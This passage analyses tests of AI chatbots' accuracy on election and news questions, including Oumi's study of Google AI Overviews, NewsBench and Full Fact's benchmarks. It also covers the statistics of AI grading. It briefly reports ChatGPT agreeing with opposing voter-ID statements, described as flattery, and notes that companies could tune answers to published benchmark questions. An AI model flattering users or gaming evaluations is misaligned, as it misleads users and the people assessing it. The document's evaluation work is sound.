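The effect of testing through an API instead of the consumer chatbot depends on which safeguards the API lacks. In February 2024, after the test, Anthropic announced a pop-up that would direct US users with election questions to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voting information site. The company told Proof News that the pop-up would not appear through the API. The pop-up offers voters a better source but doesn't change the chatbot's answer, so its absence from the API would not affect the error rate.

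Other differences can change the answer itself. A company may give the model extra instructions in its app, or the tester may have to switch on web search in the API. Search is especially important for elections. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) point out in *Inside AI's election news diet* that the model has to get any current information about a race from pages it finds. Accuracy on news questions fell sharply when Suzgun and colleagues switched search off.

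Anthropic's objection explains why the API results might be too high, but not by how much. The nonprofit's website check is better evidence, though its strength depends on the number of answers. With 60 answers, a failure rate of one in three would have a margin of error of 12 percentage points, so the true website and API rates could differ considerably even if the measured rates looked comparable.

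To settle the dispute, a tester could put the same questions to Claude through both routes on the same day. The tester would record the search settings on each route, and graders would not know which route had produced an answer. Only the questions with different outcomes would then affect the comparison. If *b* questions fail only through the API and *c* fail only on the website, out of *n* questions, the difference in failure rates and its margin of error are approximately:

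(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose that out of 300 questions, 100 fail through the API and 80 on the website, including 60 that fail on both. Then 40 fail only through the API (b) and 20 fail only on the website (c). The API's failure rate is 6.7 percentage points higher, with a margin of 5.0 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the tester had used a separate set of 300 questions for each route, the margin would have been about 7.3 points, and the same difference would have been inconclusive.

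The tester should also repeat each question within each route to measure how much an assistant's answers vary when the route stays the same. If the website still did better, the tester could run the API again with search and any published instructions added, to find out which was responsible.

Results from tests of the consumer product may not apply to every user. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* described work by Adam Berinsky, Charles Stewart III and Chara Podimata on how chatbots answer voters. The researchers considered it too early to draw firm conclusions about accuracy. However, a test with a new account could miss differences between users.

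A tester may not need the API to collect a large sample. Voting Monitor's *2026 Senate Toss-Ups* describes a daily measurement of "consumer AI products" that has collected 274,931 answers. If those answers came from the products themselves, a tester should be able to run a comparison of a few hundred questions.

### Changes since 2024

The 2024 panel included more than 40 state and local election officials and AI experts. They rated 130 answers, one from each of the five models to each of 26 questions, and a majority of raters judged 51% inaccurate. Counting every answer that at least one rater judged inaccurate raises the figure to 63%, so raters disagreed about at least one answer in ten.

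The chatbots had particular trouble with questions about where to vote. The panel asked about seven postcodes, and Gemini gave inaccurate answers for six. For a postcode in North Philadelphia, it answered that no such voting precinct existed in the United States, and the experts unanimously rated this answer harmful. GPT-4 did much better because it linked to official sites instead of listing polling places. Across the whole test, inaccurate answers were longer on average than accurate ones.

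The Reuters Institute reported much better results from the UK general election that July. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 100 questions on their default settings. Forty-five were about voting and election basics, 48 about claims that fact-checkers had examined, and seven about policy. ChatGPT answered 78% correctly and Perplexity 83%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gemini answered only ten of the 100 questions, probably because Google had restricted what it could say about elections.

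The contrast with the American test doesn't mean that chatbots improved greatly in five months. The Reuters Institute's researchers counted an answer as correct if its main point was right, even if it contained a smaller error. ChatGPT and Perplexity also usually linked to web sources, and published fact-checks contained the answers to many of the questions. ChatGPT's most cited source was Full Fact, one of the two fact-checkers that provided the questions. Answers to local questions could still be badly wrong. When the researchers asked who was standing in the Welsh constituency of Blaenau Gwent and Rhymney, only one of the people Perplexity named was a real candidate.

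Refusals seem to have become less common since then. In 2026, Gemini gave Wedgewood's poll figures in answer to questions that its 2024 restrictions would probably have blocked. As in NewsGuard's tests, an assistant that answers more questions can give both more useful answers and more misleading ones.

Accuracy has probably improved too. The midterm test's 13.9% is far below the 51% of 2024, although the questions, products and grading all differed. A separate study by the States United Democracy Center (2026) examined nearly 1,000 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI, collected in autumn 2025 and the following winter. It found improvements, but the answers directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* reported that chatbots were avoiding some of the obvious errors of earlier models but still gave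 less complete information than state and local sources.

Election officials could help by making current rules easier for assistants to find, but many lack the resources. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes research in which Isabel Linzer and Lia Merivaki called for more resources for officials and closer coordination with AI companies.

### Tests in Scotland and Hungary

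The British think tank Demos tested AI services on questions about three constituencies in the 2026 Scottish election. The services gave misinformation in response to 34% of the questions, according to the newsletter Anchor Change. Some answers gave the wrong election date or invented scandals, and others told people they needed identification to vote. Voters need identification in elections to the UK Parliament but not the Scottish Parliament, so an assistant could make this mistake by finding an official page about the wrong kind of election.

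The Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties), a campaign group, tested voting advice from ChatGPT and Gemini before Hungary's 2026 election. Its report *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026) describes how the group gave the chatbots sets of political beliefs that matched particular parties' positions, then asked which party to vote for or how closely each party matched. The beliefs came from Voksmonitor, a Hungarian website that compares users' views with party positions, so the testers knew which party each set should match.

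Liberties concluded that neither chatbot gave reliable guidance and both struggled to match certain preferences to the right party. This method lets graders check voting advice against a correct answer, but that answer depends on how Voksmonitor classified the parties. A voter who cares far more about one issue than the others could also reasonably choose a different party from the one with the most matching positions.

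## The New York Times test of Google's AI Overviews

The New York Times tested Google's AI Overviews on questions whose answers should not change over time. At the newspaper's request, an AI start-up called Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches in October 2025 and repeated them in February 2026. Between the two rounds, Google replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3 as the model that handled the most complex questions.

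The newspaper published the results in April 2026, in an article that the Miami Herald also ran as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* Over four months, accuracy had risen from 85% to 91%, and the share of correct answers that were ungrounded from 37% to 56%. Google launched Gemini 3.5 that May, as Ortiz (2026) noted in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, so the figures may not describe current AI Overviews.

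### The SimpleQA questions

Oumi took its questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2024. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how people OpenAI calls AI trainers wrote the questions. Each question needed a single, indisputable answer that would not change over time, and the writer had to link to a page that supported it. One question was which US television station first aired the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect* (KVOS-TV). A second trainer answered each question without seeing the first's answer, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two agreed.

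The trainers also had to make the questions difficult. They checked how four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, answered each question and discarded it if none was wrong. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that the benchmark is for models without internet access. The trainers therefore tended to keep facts that models had not memorised, which may still be easy to look up. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions.

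To score a model, a second model compares each response with the reference answer. A response is *correct* if it contains the full reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. It is *incorrect* if it contradicts the reference answer, even with a hedge, and *not attempted* if it does neither. OpenAI then combines two rates into an F-score:

F = 2CA / (C + A)

The F-score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions a model answered correctly and the share it answered correctly among those it attempted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 28.9% and 44.5%, which gives an F-score of 35. GPT-4o attempted almost every question, was right 38% of the time and had an F-score of 38. Oumi reported only correct and incorrect answers, so its 91% is plain accuracy.

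Some of the reference answers are wrong. After a third trainer answered 1,000 of the questions, OpenAI examined the disagreements and estimated that about 3% of the benchmark was faulty. Some questions were ambiguous, and reputable sources disagreed on others.

Google researchers cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions in a corrected version, *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025). They made most of the cuts for reasons other than wrong answers, removing questions that shared a source page, near-duplicates (119 questions were about when Colombian municipalities were founded) and questions whose source sites restricted AI companies' use of their content. They also balanced the topics and types of answer.

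Haas and colleagues then corrected or removed questions with conflicting sources, and allowed a margin for many numerical answers. The original grader marked 8,333 as the wrong number of UN Volunteers in 2019 because the reference answer was 8,282. The new version accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Finally, they dropped questions that every leading model they checked answered correctly, to keep the benchmark difficult.

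### How Oumi graded the overviews

Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, explains Oumi's procedure. A program typed each question into Google through an automated browser, took a screenshot of the AI Overview and converted it to text. It also collected the passages the overview linked to. GPT-5 then compared the overview with SimpleQA's reference answer, while Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, checked whether the linked passages supported each claim.

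Oumi analysed an overview only if every link led to a specific passage that its program could find. In February, this left 1,609 of the 4,326 questions. The 91% figure has a margin of sampling error of about 1.4 percentage points, but it covers little more than a third of the searches. The excluded overviews may have been better or worse.

GPT-5 checked only the answer to the question, so an overview could pass and still contain a false statement. This probably happened with an overview about the former baseball pitcher Dick Drago, which gave his correct age at death but the wrong date of death, according to Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews*. If the question asked only for his age, the overview would count as correct under Oumi's rules. It would also count as ungrounded unless a linked passage contained the same wrong date.

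The errors had different causes. When asked what year Bob Marley's home became a museum, the AI Overview said 1987, although a Jamaican newspaper had reported the opening in May 1986. One of its three links led to a Facebook page that didn't mention the opening, another to a travel blog with inexact information, and the third to a Wikipedia page that gave both years. In another case, the overview contradicted its own source, saying there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame while linking to the Hall's website, which listed him as a member.

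Facebook was the second most cited site in the analysis and Reddit the fourth. Facebook made up 7% of citations in inaccurate overviews and 5% in accurate ones. Only about one overview in eleven was inaccurate, so the two-point difference could easily be due to chance and isn't good evidence that Facebook caused the errors.

### How many answers lacked support

Of the 1,609 overviews from February, Oumi judged 39% correct and fully supported, 52% correct but with at least one unsupported claim, and 9% incorrect. This means 57% of the correct answers were ungrounded, close to the published 56%.

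This standard is strict because one unsupported claim makes the whole answer ungrounded. The overviews contained about three claims each, and the linked passages supported 67% of all claims. If each claim's chance of being supported were independent of the others, about 30% of overviews with three claims would have been fully supported (0.67³).

HallOumi++ also appears to have received only the linked passages and each page's title and address. If so, it would have counted a claim as unsupported even if the evidence appeared elsewhere on the same page. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, checked claims against the full text of the cited pages and found that 11% lacked support, although they used different searches and a different AI judge.

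The reported rise in ungrounded answers comes from a much smaller sample than the February figures. Webb compares the two rounds using 158 questions for which Oumi had usable overviews both times. The ungrounded share rose from 37% to 56% of all overviews, including incorrect ones, and from about 42% to 60% of correct answers. Chance is unlikely to explain either increase, since a 19-point rise in a sample this small has a margin of error of about 11 points.

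The improvement is less certain on these 158 questions, where accuracy rose from 89% to 94%, a change within the margin of error of about six points. The published rise from 85% to 91% would exceed its margin of error if the October sample was about as large as February's, but Webb does not give the October sample's size. The two samples may also have contained different questions, depending on which overviews Oumi could use each time.

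### Tens of millions of wrong answers an hour

The newspaper reported that Google provides "tens of millions of erroneous answers every hour". The calculation starts with the number of searches, which Google (2025) put at more than 5 trillion a year, or about 570 million an hour. At a 9% error rate, that gives about 51 million wrong answers an hour. Other outlets reached different totals from the same test. TechSpot reported more than 57 million an hour. Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, reported up to 225 billion a year, or about 26 million an hour, which is what a 9% error rate would produce if half of all searches showed an overview.

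The number of wrong answers depends on three quantities:

wrong answers per hour = searches per hour × share with an AI Overview × error rate

The figure of 51 million is correct only if every search shows an AI Overview and ordinary searches produce errors as often as SimpleQA questions do. Not every search shows one, and estimates of the share that do vary widely. A Pew Research Center study found AI summaries on 18% of 68,879 real searches in March 2025, according to TheWrap's *Google's AI Summaries Have Chopped Article Clicks Down by Half*. In March and April 2026, Xu and colleagues found overviews on 13.7% of trending US searches, and on 64.7% of those phrased as questions. Half of their searches were about sport, so the lower figure may not apply to searches in general. By July, Similarweb and Semrush, two companies that track web traffic and search results, put the share at 43% and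 48%, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026).

No one outside Google knows the error rate for ordinary searches, so the table combines these estimates of the share with four possible error rates. The 9% and 15% are Oumi's results from February and October, and the lower two are hypothetical. Each cell shows the number of wrong answers per hour, in millions.

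| Searches with an AI Overview | 1% wrong | 3% wrong | 9% wrong | 15% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.7 | 17 | 51 | 86 |
| 43% (Similarweb) | 2.5 | 7.4 | 22 | 37 |
| 18% (Pew) | 1.0 | 3.1 | 9.2 | 15 |
| 13.7% (trending searches) | 0.8 | 2.3 | 7.0 | 12 |

At an error rate of 9%, Google would have to show overviews on at least 39% of searches to produce 20 million wrong answers an hour. "Tens of millions" is therefore possible, but only with assumptions near the upper end. Even the lowest figure in the table amounts to about 19 million wrong answers a day.

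The number of errors could be higher than estimated, because the figure of 5 trillion searches a year dates from January 2025, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Answers Over 5 Trillion Searches Per Year* (2025), and the number of searches has probably grown since. It could also be lower, because many searches, such as those for gift ideas or a recipe, have no single correct answer, so an error rate from factual questions doesn't apply to them.

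### Google's objections

Google said the study had "serious holes". It objected that SimpleQA contains errors, that its questions don't reflect what people search for, and that Oumi used one AI to grade another. Google had less reason to object to how Oumi accessed AI Overviews, since it used the public search page. Maarten Sap, who studies language processing at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that this was a good method and the only one available, because such products usually have no API that researchers can use.

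SimpleQA does contain errors, as Google says, and they matter more when a product scores above 90%. If 3% of the questions are faulty and Oumi wrongly marked the overview as incorrect on all of them, the true error rate would be about 6%, and the hourly total would fall by a third. Faulty questions can also make the measured error rate too low, because an overview that repeats a wrong reference answer counts as correct.

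The share of faulty questions may be higher than 3%. Haas and colleagues removed 145 (12%) of the last 1,218 questions they checked for conflicting sources. However, they had already favoured questions that leading models got wrong, and a faulty reference answer makes a model more likely to be marked wrong. The share in the full benchmark is therefore probably below 12%.

Webb replied that Gemini models' scores on the original and corrected benchmarks differ by no more than about three points. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because changes to the benchmark can offset each other. Between checking the sources and allowing margins for numbers, Haas and colleagues raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0 to 58.4. They then removed easy questions, which lowered it to 55.6, close to the original 55.1.

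In a letter to a UK parliamentary committee later that April, Google (2026) cited Gemini 3 Pro's score of 72.1% on the corrected benchmark, SimpleQA Verified, as an indicator of the accuracy of its AI search features, including AI Overviews. But Haas and colleagues designed SimpleQA Verified to test models' factual recall without search, and reported "near perfect performance" when models could use tools. Oumi's test is better evidence about AI Overviews because it used the product itself. Google could address the problem of faulty questions by running AI Overviews on SimpleQA Verified and publishing the result.

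The objection to AI grading is weak when applied to the accuracy results. Comparing an answer with a short reference answer is a simple task, and when Wei and colleagues read 300 responses that their AI grader had marked, they disagreed with only two of its grades. Longer answers and approximate numbers are harder to grade, so Oumi's grader may have made more mistakes. But Google's researchers also used an OpenAI model to grade responses to SimpleQA Verified.

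AI grading is a bigger problem for the ungrounded rate. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) used the public version of HallOumi to check AI Overviews on health questions and compared its verdicts with those of human coders on 100 statements. HallOumi and the coders agreed on 81. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, the coders found support where HallOumi did not. If HallOumi++ is similarly strict, Oumi's figure for ungrounded answers is too high.

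Oumi checked HallOumi++ by hand on 25 accurate overviews and found no false positives and about 3% false negatives. The sample was small, and outsiders could not repeat the check because Oumi had not released the model. Oumi also has a commercial reason to publicise its results, since it promotes HallOumi as an example of what customers can build with its technology.

Sap called the objection about unrepresentative questions "somewhat valid". Few people ask which station first showed a Canadian reality series, and many ordinary questions are easier. Others are harder because they concern recent news. Oumi's test could not have caught errors on those, because every SimpleQA question had to be answerable by the end of 2023. The newspaper described one such error, in which a man asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The AI Overview replied that there were no credible reports of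 his death, directly above a Daily Mail headline about it.

The FACTS benchmark, which Google also cited in its letter, has a similar weakness. According to *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), the part that tests models' knowledge started with questions that reflected users' interests, but its developers then kept only those that were difficult for models. To estimate the error rate for ordinary searches, Google would need to grade the answers to a random sample of them.

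### The missing comparison with ordinary search

The Decoder noted that the study did not show whether people would have found better answers in ordinary search results. Some web pages are also wrong, and people can misread accurate ones. In the comparison NPR ran with NewsGuard, AI summaries failed more often than search engines, but that test was about foreign propaganda.

OpenAI's check of SimpleQA provides a rough human baseline. A third trainer matched the reference answer on 94.4% of 1,000 questions, or 95.9% after OpenAI corrected the AI grader's mistakes. Of the 41 remaining errors, 13 were the trainer's own and 28 came from faulty questions. AI Overviews did somewhat worse, at 91%. But the trainer had to research each question and cite a source, and someone glancing at search results might make more mistakes.

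If AI Overviews appear on 43% of searches, Google shows about 245 million an hour. If 9% of those are wrong, and people using ordinary results would get 5% of the same questions wrong, the overviews would add about 10 million errors an hour. If people using ordinary results would instead get 12% wrong, the overviews would prevent about 7 million errors an hour.

A tester could compare error rates with and without AI Overviews by giving the same questions to two groups, showing the Overviews to only one, and grading the answers people reach. Checking whether the search results contain the right answer would not be enough, because people often don't open them. In the Pew study, people clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits when Google showed an AI summary and on 15% when it didn't. They clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits with a summary.

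## NewsBench and the Full Fact benchmark

The EBU, the Tow Center and The New York Times have each published only one or two rounds of tests. In 2026, Forum AI and Full Fact set out to test chatbots continually. Forum AI put thousands of prompts to four chatbots and had AI judges grade the answers. Full Fact asked a much shorter list of questions every day, and its staff graded answers by hand.

### What NewsBench measures

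Forum AI launched NewsBench in May 2026. The company's chief executive, Campbell Brown, used to run news partnerships at Meta, and several of its founding team come from journalism. Forum AI put 3,136 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok and collected 12,542 answers on politics, foreign affairs, the economy, healthcare, education and consumer matters.

The judges graded each answer on factual accuracy, neutrality and source quality. According to the paper *NewsBench* (2026), an answer passes on accuracy only if it contains no false verifiable claim. About 30% of answers failed. The failure rate was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok.

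The errors varied greatly in seriousness. Gemini said that health insurance premiums in Arkansas were rising by 65–67% in 2026, but the approved average increase was about 22%. Other answers gave a stock price that was wrong by a few dollars or a market date that was wrong by a day. NewsBench counts all of these as failures, whereas the 17% in the EBU and BBC study covers only errors that could materially mislead the reader.

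Long answers are also more likely to fail because they contain more claims. If 2% of a chatbot's claims were false, about 10% of its five-claim answers would fail, compared with about 40% of its 25-claim answers (1 − 0.98²⁵). Differences in length alone could therefore produce a gap as wide as the one between ChatGPT and Claude. To separate length from reliability, Forum AI would need to report the share of claims that were false as well as the share of answers that failed.

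The overall error rate also depends on the mix of prompts. Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* reports error rates of 44% on breaking news and 26% on "evergreen" subjects. If every prompt had one of these two labels, about a fifth concerned breaking news. An even split would have raised the overall rate to 35%.

Forum AI called finance a particular weak spot and reported that Claude (43%) and Grok (37%) had the highest error rates there. But Claude's rate was only two percentage points above its overall rate, and Grok's was six points below its own, so these figures don't show that finance was unusually difficult for either chatbot.

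The judges consider the prompt as well as the answer when they assess neutrality. Forum AI tested the statements "voter ID laws protect democracy" and "voter ID laws threaten democracy". ChatGPT agreed with both and Grok took the right-wing position both times, so each failed twice, while Claude and Gemini passed. Nearly a quarter of all answers failed on neutrality. ChatGPT's failures leaned left about 16 times as often as right, but that ratio excludes failures without a political direction. Agreeing with users on both sides of an issue is also a sign of flattery rather than political bias.

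A correct answer can still have a poor source. The judges score source quality from 0 to 100. Forum AI also counted citations of foreign state-controlled media, which appeared in about 15% of answers overall and 35% of those on foreign policy. Claude cited Global Times, a Chinese state-run tabloid, when asked what form of government the United States has.

### How the results add up to 90%

Forum AI reported that 90% of answers about the US midterm elections failed on at least one of the three dimensions. Since 36% contained a factual error, the other 54% must have failed only on neutrality or sources.

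The rates for all topics are too low to explain this. Even if no answer failed on more than one dimension, the 36% with a factual error, 25% with a neutrality failure and 15% with a state-controlled source would total only 76%. Election answers must therefore have done worse than average on neutrality or sources, or Forum AI must have used a broader definition of bad sourcing.

The definition of a "flawed" answer is unclear. Forum AI's announcement mentions citations of state-controlled outlets, but The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes the broader phrase "source selection". More than 45% of all answers cited a commercial source, such as a retailer or an investment bank. If the 90% includes some of these answers, many of the "flawed" answers may have been accurate and politically neutral. Separate election rates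 for neutrality and sourcing would settle the question, but the announcement doesn't give them.

Claude had the highest average score for source quality, 81.5, but the second-highest rate of factual errors. *NewsBench* therefore recommends evaluating sourcing and accuracy separately. In May, Forum AI had told Bloomberg that the answers with the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain errors. Averages for four chatbots can't establish this stronger claim, because the pattern might not hold among any one chatbot's answers.

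### How Forum AI calibrated its judges

Forum AI had 12,542 answers to grade and needed judges faster than the 271 journalists in the EBU and BBC study. It recruited former cabinet officials, economists, journalists and national security specialists from both main US parties. Forum AI's *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts* explains how the company interviewed experts about what makes a good answer and turned their reasoning into written criteria. The experts then applied the criteria to real chatbot answers, and the company revised the wording where they disagreed.

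Forum AI then gave the AI judges the experts' ratings and reasoning, and adjusted the judges until they matched the experts' consensus 86% of the time. The company refers the hardest cases to its experts and leadership.

The judges can be no better than the expert panel they imitate. Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* describes the selection of experts as arguably the most consequential design choice. It matters especially for neutrality, because no outside fact can show that the experts' consensus is wrong. On accuracy, a judge that agrees with the experts can still be wrong about whether a claim is true.

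The 86% may not apply to accuracy. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), which sets out the method, presents validation results only for source quality and neutrality. To grade accuracy, the system must extract each claim and then verify it, and the paper describes this part as "at an earlier stage of validation", with results to follow. The paper therefore doesn't give the error rates needed to interpret the 30% figure, which Forum AI had published months earlier.

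### Correcting for the judges' mistakes

Even a validated 86% would leave the true error rate uncertain, because a judge can make two kinds of mistake. A *false alarm* is a good answer that the judge fails, and a *miss* is a bad answer that it passes. False alarms make the published error rate too high, and misses make it too low. If an auditor knows how often each happens, it can correct the result:

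true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)

The false-alarm rate is the share of good answers that the judge fails, and the miss rate is the share of bad answers that it passes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, which the statisticians Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the fact that the answers a judge fails are the bad ones it catches plus the good ones it wrongly rejects.

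Suppose the judge misjudges 14% of good answers and 14% of bad ones, which produces 86% agreement. An observed error rate of 30% then implies a true rate of about 22%, since (0.30 − 0.14) / 0.72 = 0.22. But the same judge could not have produced ChatGPT's 9% error rate, because it would fail about 14% of answers even if all of them were correct.

Other combinations also fit. Each row of this table would produce 86% agreement and an observed rate of 30%.

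| Good answers wrongly failed | Bad answers wrongly passed | True error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 0% | 16% |
| 14% | 14% | 22% |
| 9% | 25% | 32% |
| 0% | 32% | 44% |

With 86% agreement, the true error rate could therefore be anywhere from 16% to 44%. If the judge treats every chatbot alike, ChatGPT's result narrows this range, because the judge would have wrongly failed at most about 9% of good answers. That rules out the top two rows. Most of the judge's mistakes would have been bad answers that it passed, and the true rate would be at least 32%, higher than the published one. This conclusion depends on the 86% applying to accuracy and to a similar mix of answers, which Forum AI has not shown.

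The judge's error rates may also differ between chatbots. If it occasionally rejects a true claim, it will wrongly fail long answers more often than short ones. If its error rates were the same for all four chatbots, correcting for them would change the size of the gaps but not the ranking.

A low observed error rate doesn't necessarily mean that errors are rare. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge of transaction software that caught only about a fifth of the known types of defect. If such a judge reported defects in 10% of cases, the true rate might be 29–56%, though the paper gives this range only as a rough illustration.

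Researchers can report both error rates fairly easily. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares an AI classifier with human labels on 164 pairs of items from scientific peer reviews. The classifier correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. If a judge with those error rates failed 30% of answers, correcting for its errors would raise the estimated failure rate only slightly, to about 32%.

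Human checks also introduce some uncertainty. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because the formula's denominator approaches zero. In the example with a corrected rate of 22%, checking 200 randomly chosen answers would leave a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The margin from sampling 12,542 independent answers is less than one point, so Forum AI would gain far more from checking its judges than from adding prompts.

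### Full Fact's daily questions

The first phase of Full Fact's benchmark lasted ten weeks and covered five models, according to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*. Full Fact's staff graded answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* lists five criteria:

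- *Factuality*: whether the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly.
- *Transparency*: whether the answer cites good sources, admits uncertainty and separates fact from opinion.
- *Timeliness*: whether the information is current.
- *Consistency*: whether the chatbot gives materially the same answer on different days and to different wordings.
- *Civic responsibility*: whether answers on democratic matters are balanced and avoid spreading misinformation.

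The results were mixed, but Full Fact found that many of the answers were reliable and accurate. On some of the more sensitive civic questions, no model repeated the central falsehood behind the question. This is better than NewsGuard's tests might suggest, though Full Fact did not ask its questions to provoke false answers.

The weaknesses mostly concerned rules and figures that had changed or did not apply everywhere. Some chatbots presented outdated information as current or missed a policy change. Others gave rules from one part of the UK as if they covered all four nations. An answer that correctly describes the rules in England but doesn't mention Scotland may contain no false claim, so it could pass NewsBench's accuracy test while leaving a Scottish reader misinformed. Full Fact's graders compared each answer with a reference answer that included the necessary caveats.

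Full Fact also found that chatbots were inconsistent about attributing claims to sources. In a few cases, the answers were clearly inconsistent over time, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer.

Repeated questioning can show whether a chatbot keeps getting the same questions wrong or makes errors at random. Suppose a chatbot gives wrong answers 10% of the time. It may get the same tenth of questions wrong every day, perhaps because the best-known web page is out of date, or it may have a 10% chance of getting any question wrong on any day. A single round would produce about the same score in both cases.

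If a chatbot's mistakes are random and independent, a user who asks three times and accepts the majority answer would cut a 10% error rate to about 3%. If the chatbot always gets the same questions wrong, asking again doesn't help and may make the user more confident in the wrong answer. Consistency is therefore useful only when the answer is right, and some changes are improvements, such as a new figure after the government has updated its statistics.

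Repeating the same 22 questions does not extend the test beyond 22 subjects. If Full Fact had graded 70 daily answers to each question and a chatbot had got 80% right, a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same question would widen the margin of error from two percentage points to about 12. The benchmark is therefore better at showing how a chatbot handles particular questions than at estimating its overall error rate.

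### Full Fact's test with viral falsehoods

Full Fact had already run a different trial, published in August 2026. From February, its reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and three versions of Gemini about the claims they were investigating, both just before and after publishing each fact-check. They used the developer interface and put neutral questions that a reader might reasonably ask.

In five months, Full Fact identified 39 major errors. The published list has 33 entries from before the fact-checks and six from afterwards, but many entries cover more than one model. Counting each model separately gives 60 wrong answers before publication and seven after. Full Fact did not say how many answers it checked, so neither count gives an error rate.

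Twenty-seven of the 33 earlier entries were about pictures or videos. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro said that a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane was real. ChatGPT mistook a video game clip for footage of Israel's missile defences. Grok and ChatGPT both said that a video of a fire near Glasgow Central Station showed Tel Aviv.

OpenAI objected that Full Fact had given the chatbots links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. This could have contributed to most of the errors, since a model that can't open a post has to guess from the surrounding text. A user who uploads the picture may get a better answer. But people also share links, and a chatbot that can't see a picture should say so instead of calling it real.

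Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel. The list gives this objection some support. Gemini 2.5 Flash appears in 11 of the earlier entries, 2.5 Pro in ten and the newer 3.1 Pro in seven, although differences this small could be due to chance. Grok appears in 23, more than twice as many as ChatGPT. X did not respond to Full Fact's request for comment.

Google also said that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. But Google ran that test after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact-checks were already online, so the test doesn't show how the website would have answered while the claims were new.

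The second round of questions shows that a published fact-check can help. All the models that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture corrected themselves, and some of the corrected answers on other claims cited Full Fact's articles. Two Gemini models still said that an AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II mission was real. Grok withdrew a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was mayor.

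Some of the corrections might have happened anyway, since chatbots can change their answers from day to day. Citations of Full Fact's articles are good evidence that the fact-checks contributed. To measure their effect, Full Fact could also repeat questions about claims that no fact-checker had yet covered and see how often those answers improved.

### Scale, openness and funding

| | NewsBench | Full Fact's benchmark |
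|---|---|---|
| Questions | 3,136 prompts | 22 in the graded set |
| Repetition | New prompts and model versions planned | Same questions daily for ten weeks |
| Grading | AI judges calibrated to experts | Full Fact staff |
| Criteria | Three | Five |
| Organisation | Company | Charity |

Forum AI's large sample lets it compare results across subjects and chatbots, but outsiders have to trust the judges. Anthropic responded to the May results by asking to review the underlying data, according to The Star. Full Fact published its questions, reference answers and analysis, so a reader who disagrees with a reference answer can see which results depend on it.

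Because Full Fact published its 22 questions, a company could improve its answers to them without improving its chatbot in general. Full Fact could guard against this by keeping some questions secret until a round is over. Forum AI's plan to add new prompts makes it harder for companies to prepare, but it also makes scores harder to compare over time. If the error rate fell from 30% to 20%, the chatbots might have improved or the new prompts might be easier. Repeating some of the old prompts in each round would help to show which.

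Both organisations argue that AI companies should not grade their own work, but both have something to gain from finding errors. *Forum AI Scales Elite Experts for LLM Evaluation* lists evaluation reports, AI judges, labelled training data and licensed news material among Forum AI's services. AI companies are the natural customers for these, and a poor score gives them a reason to buy. Full Fact is a registered charity that asks the public for donations, and its conclusion that chatbots cannot replace fact-checkers supports the case for its own work.

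An auditor could combine the two ways of grading. People would grade a random sample, AI judges would grade everything, and the auditor would use the sample to correct the judges' result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes one such method:

corrected rate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate on the sample)

The auditor chooses the weight λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. Suppose human graders find errors in 24% of 200 answers, while the judge fails 32% of the same answers and 30% of the whole collection. With λ set to 1, the corrected rate is 24 + (30 − 32), or 22%. The human graders set the standard, and the judge's grades on the much larger collection show whether the sample was unusually difficult.

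## How the findings compare with academic tests

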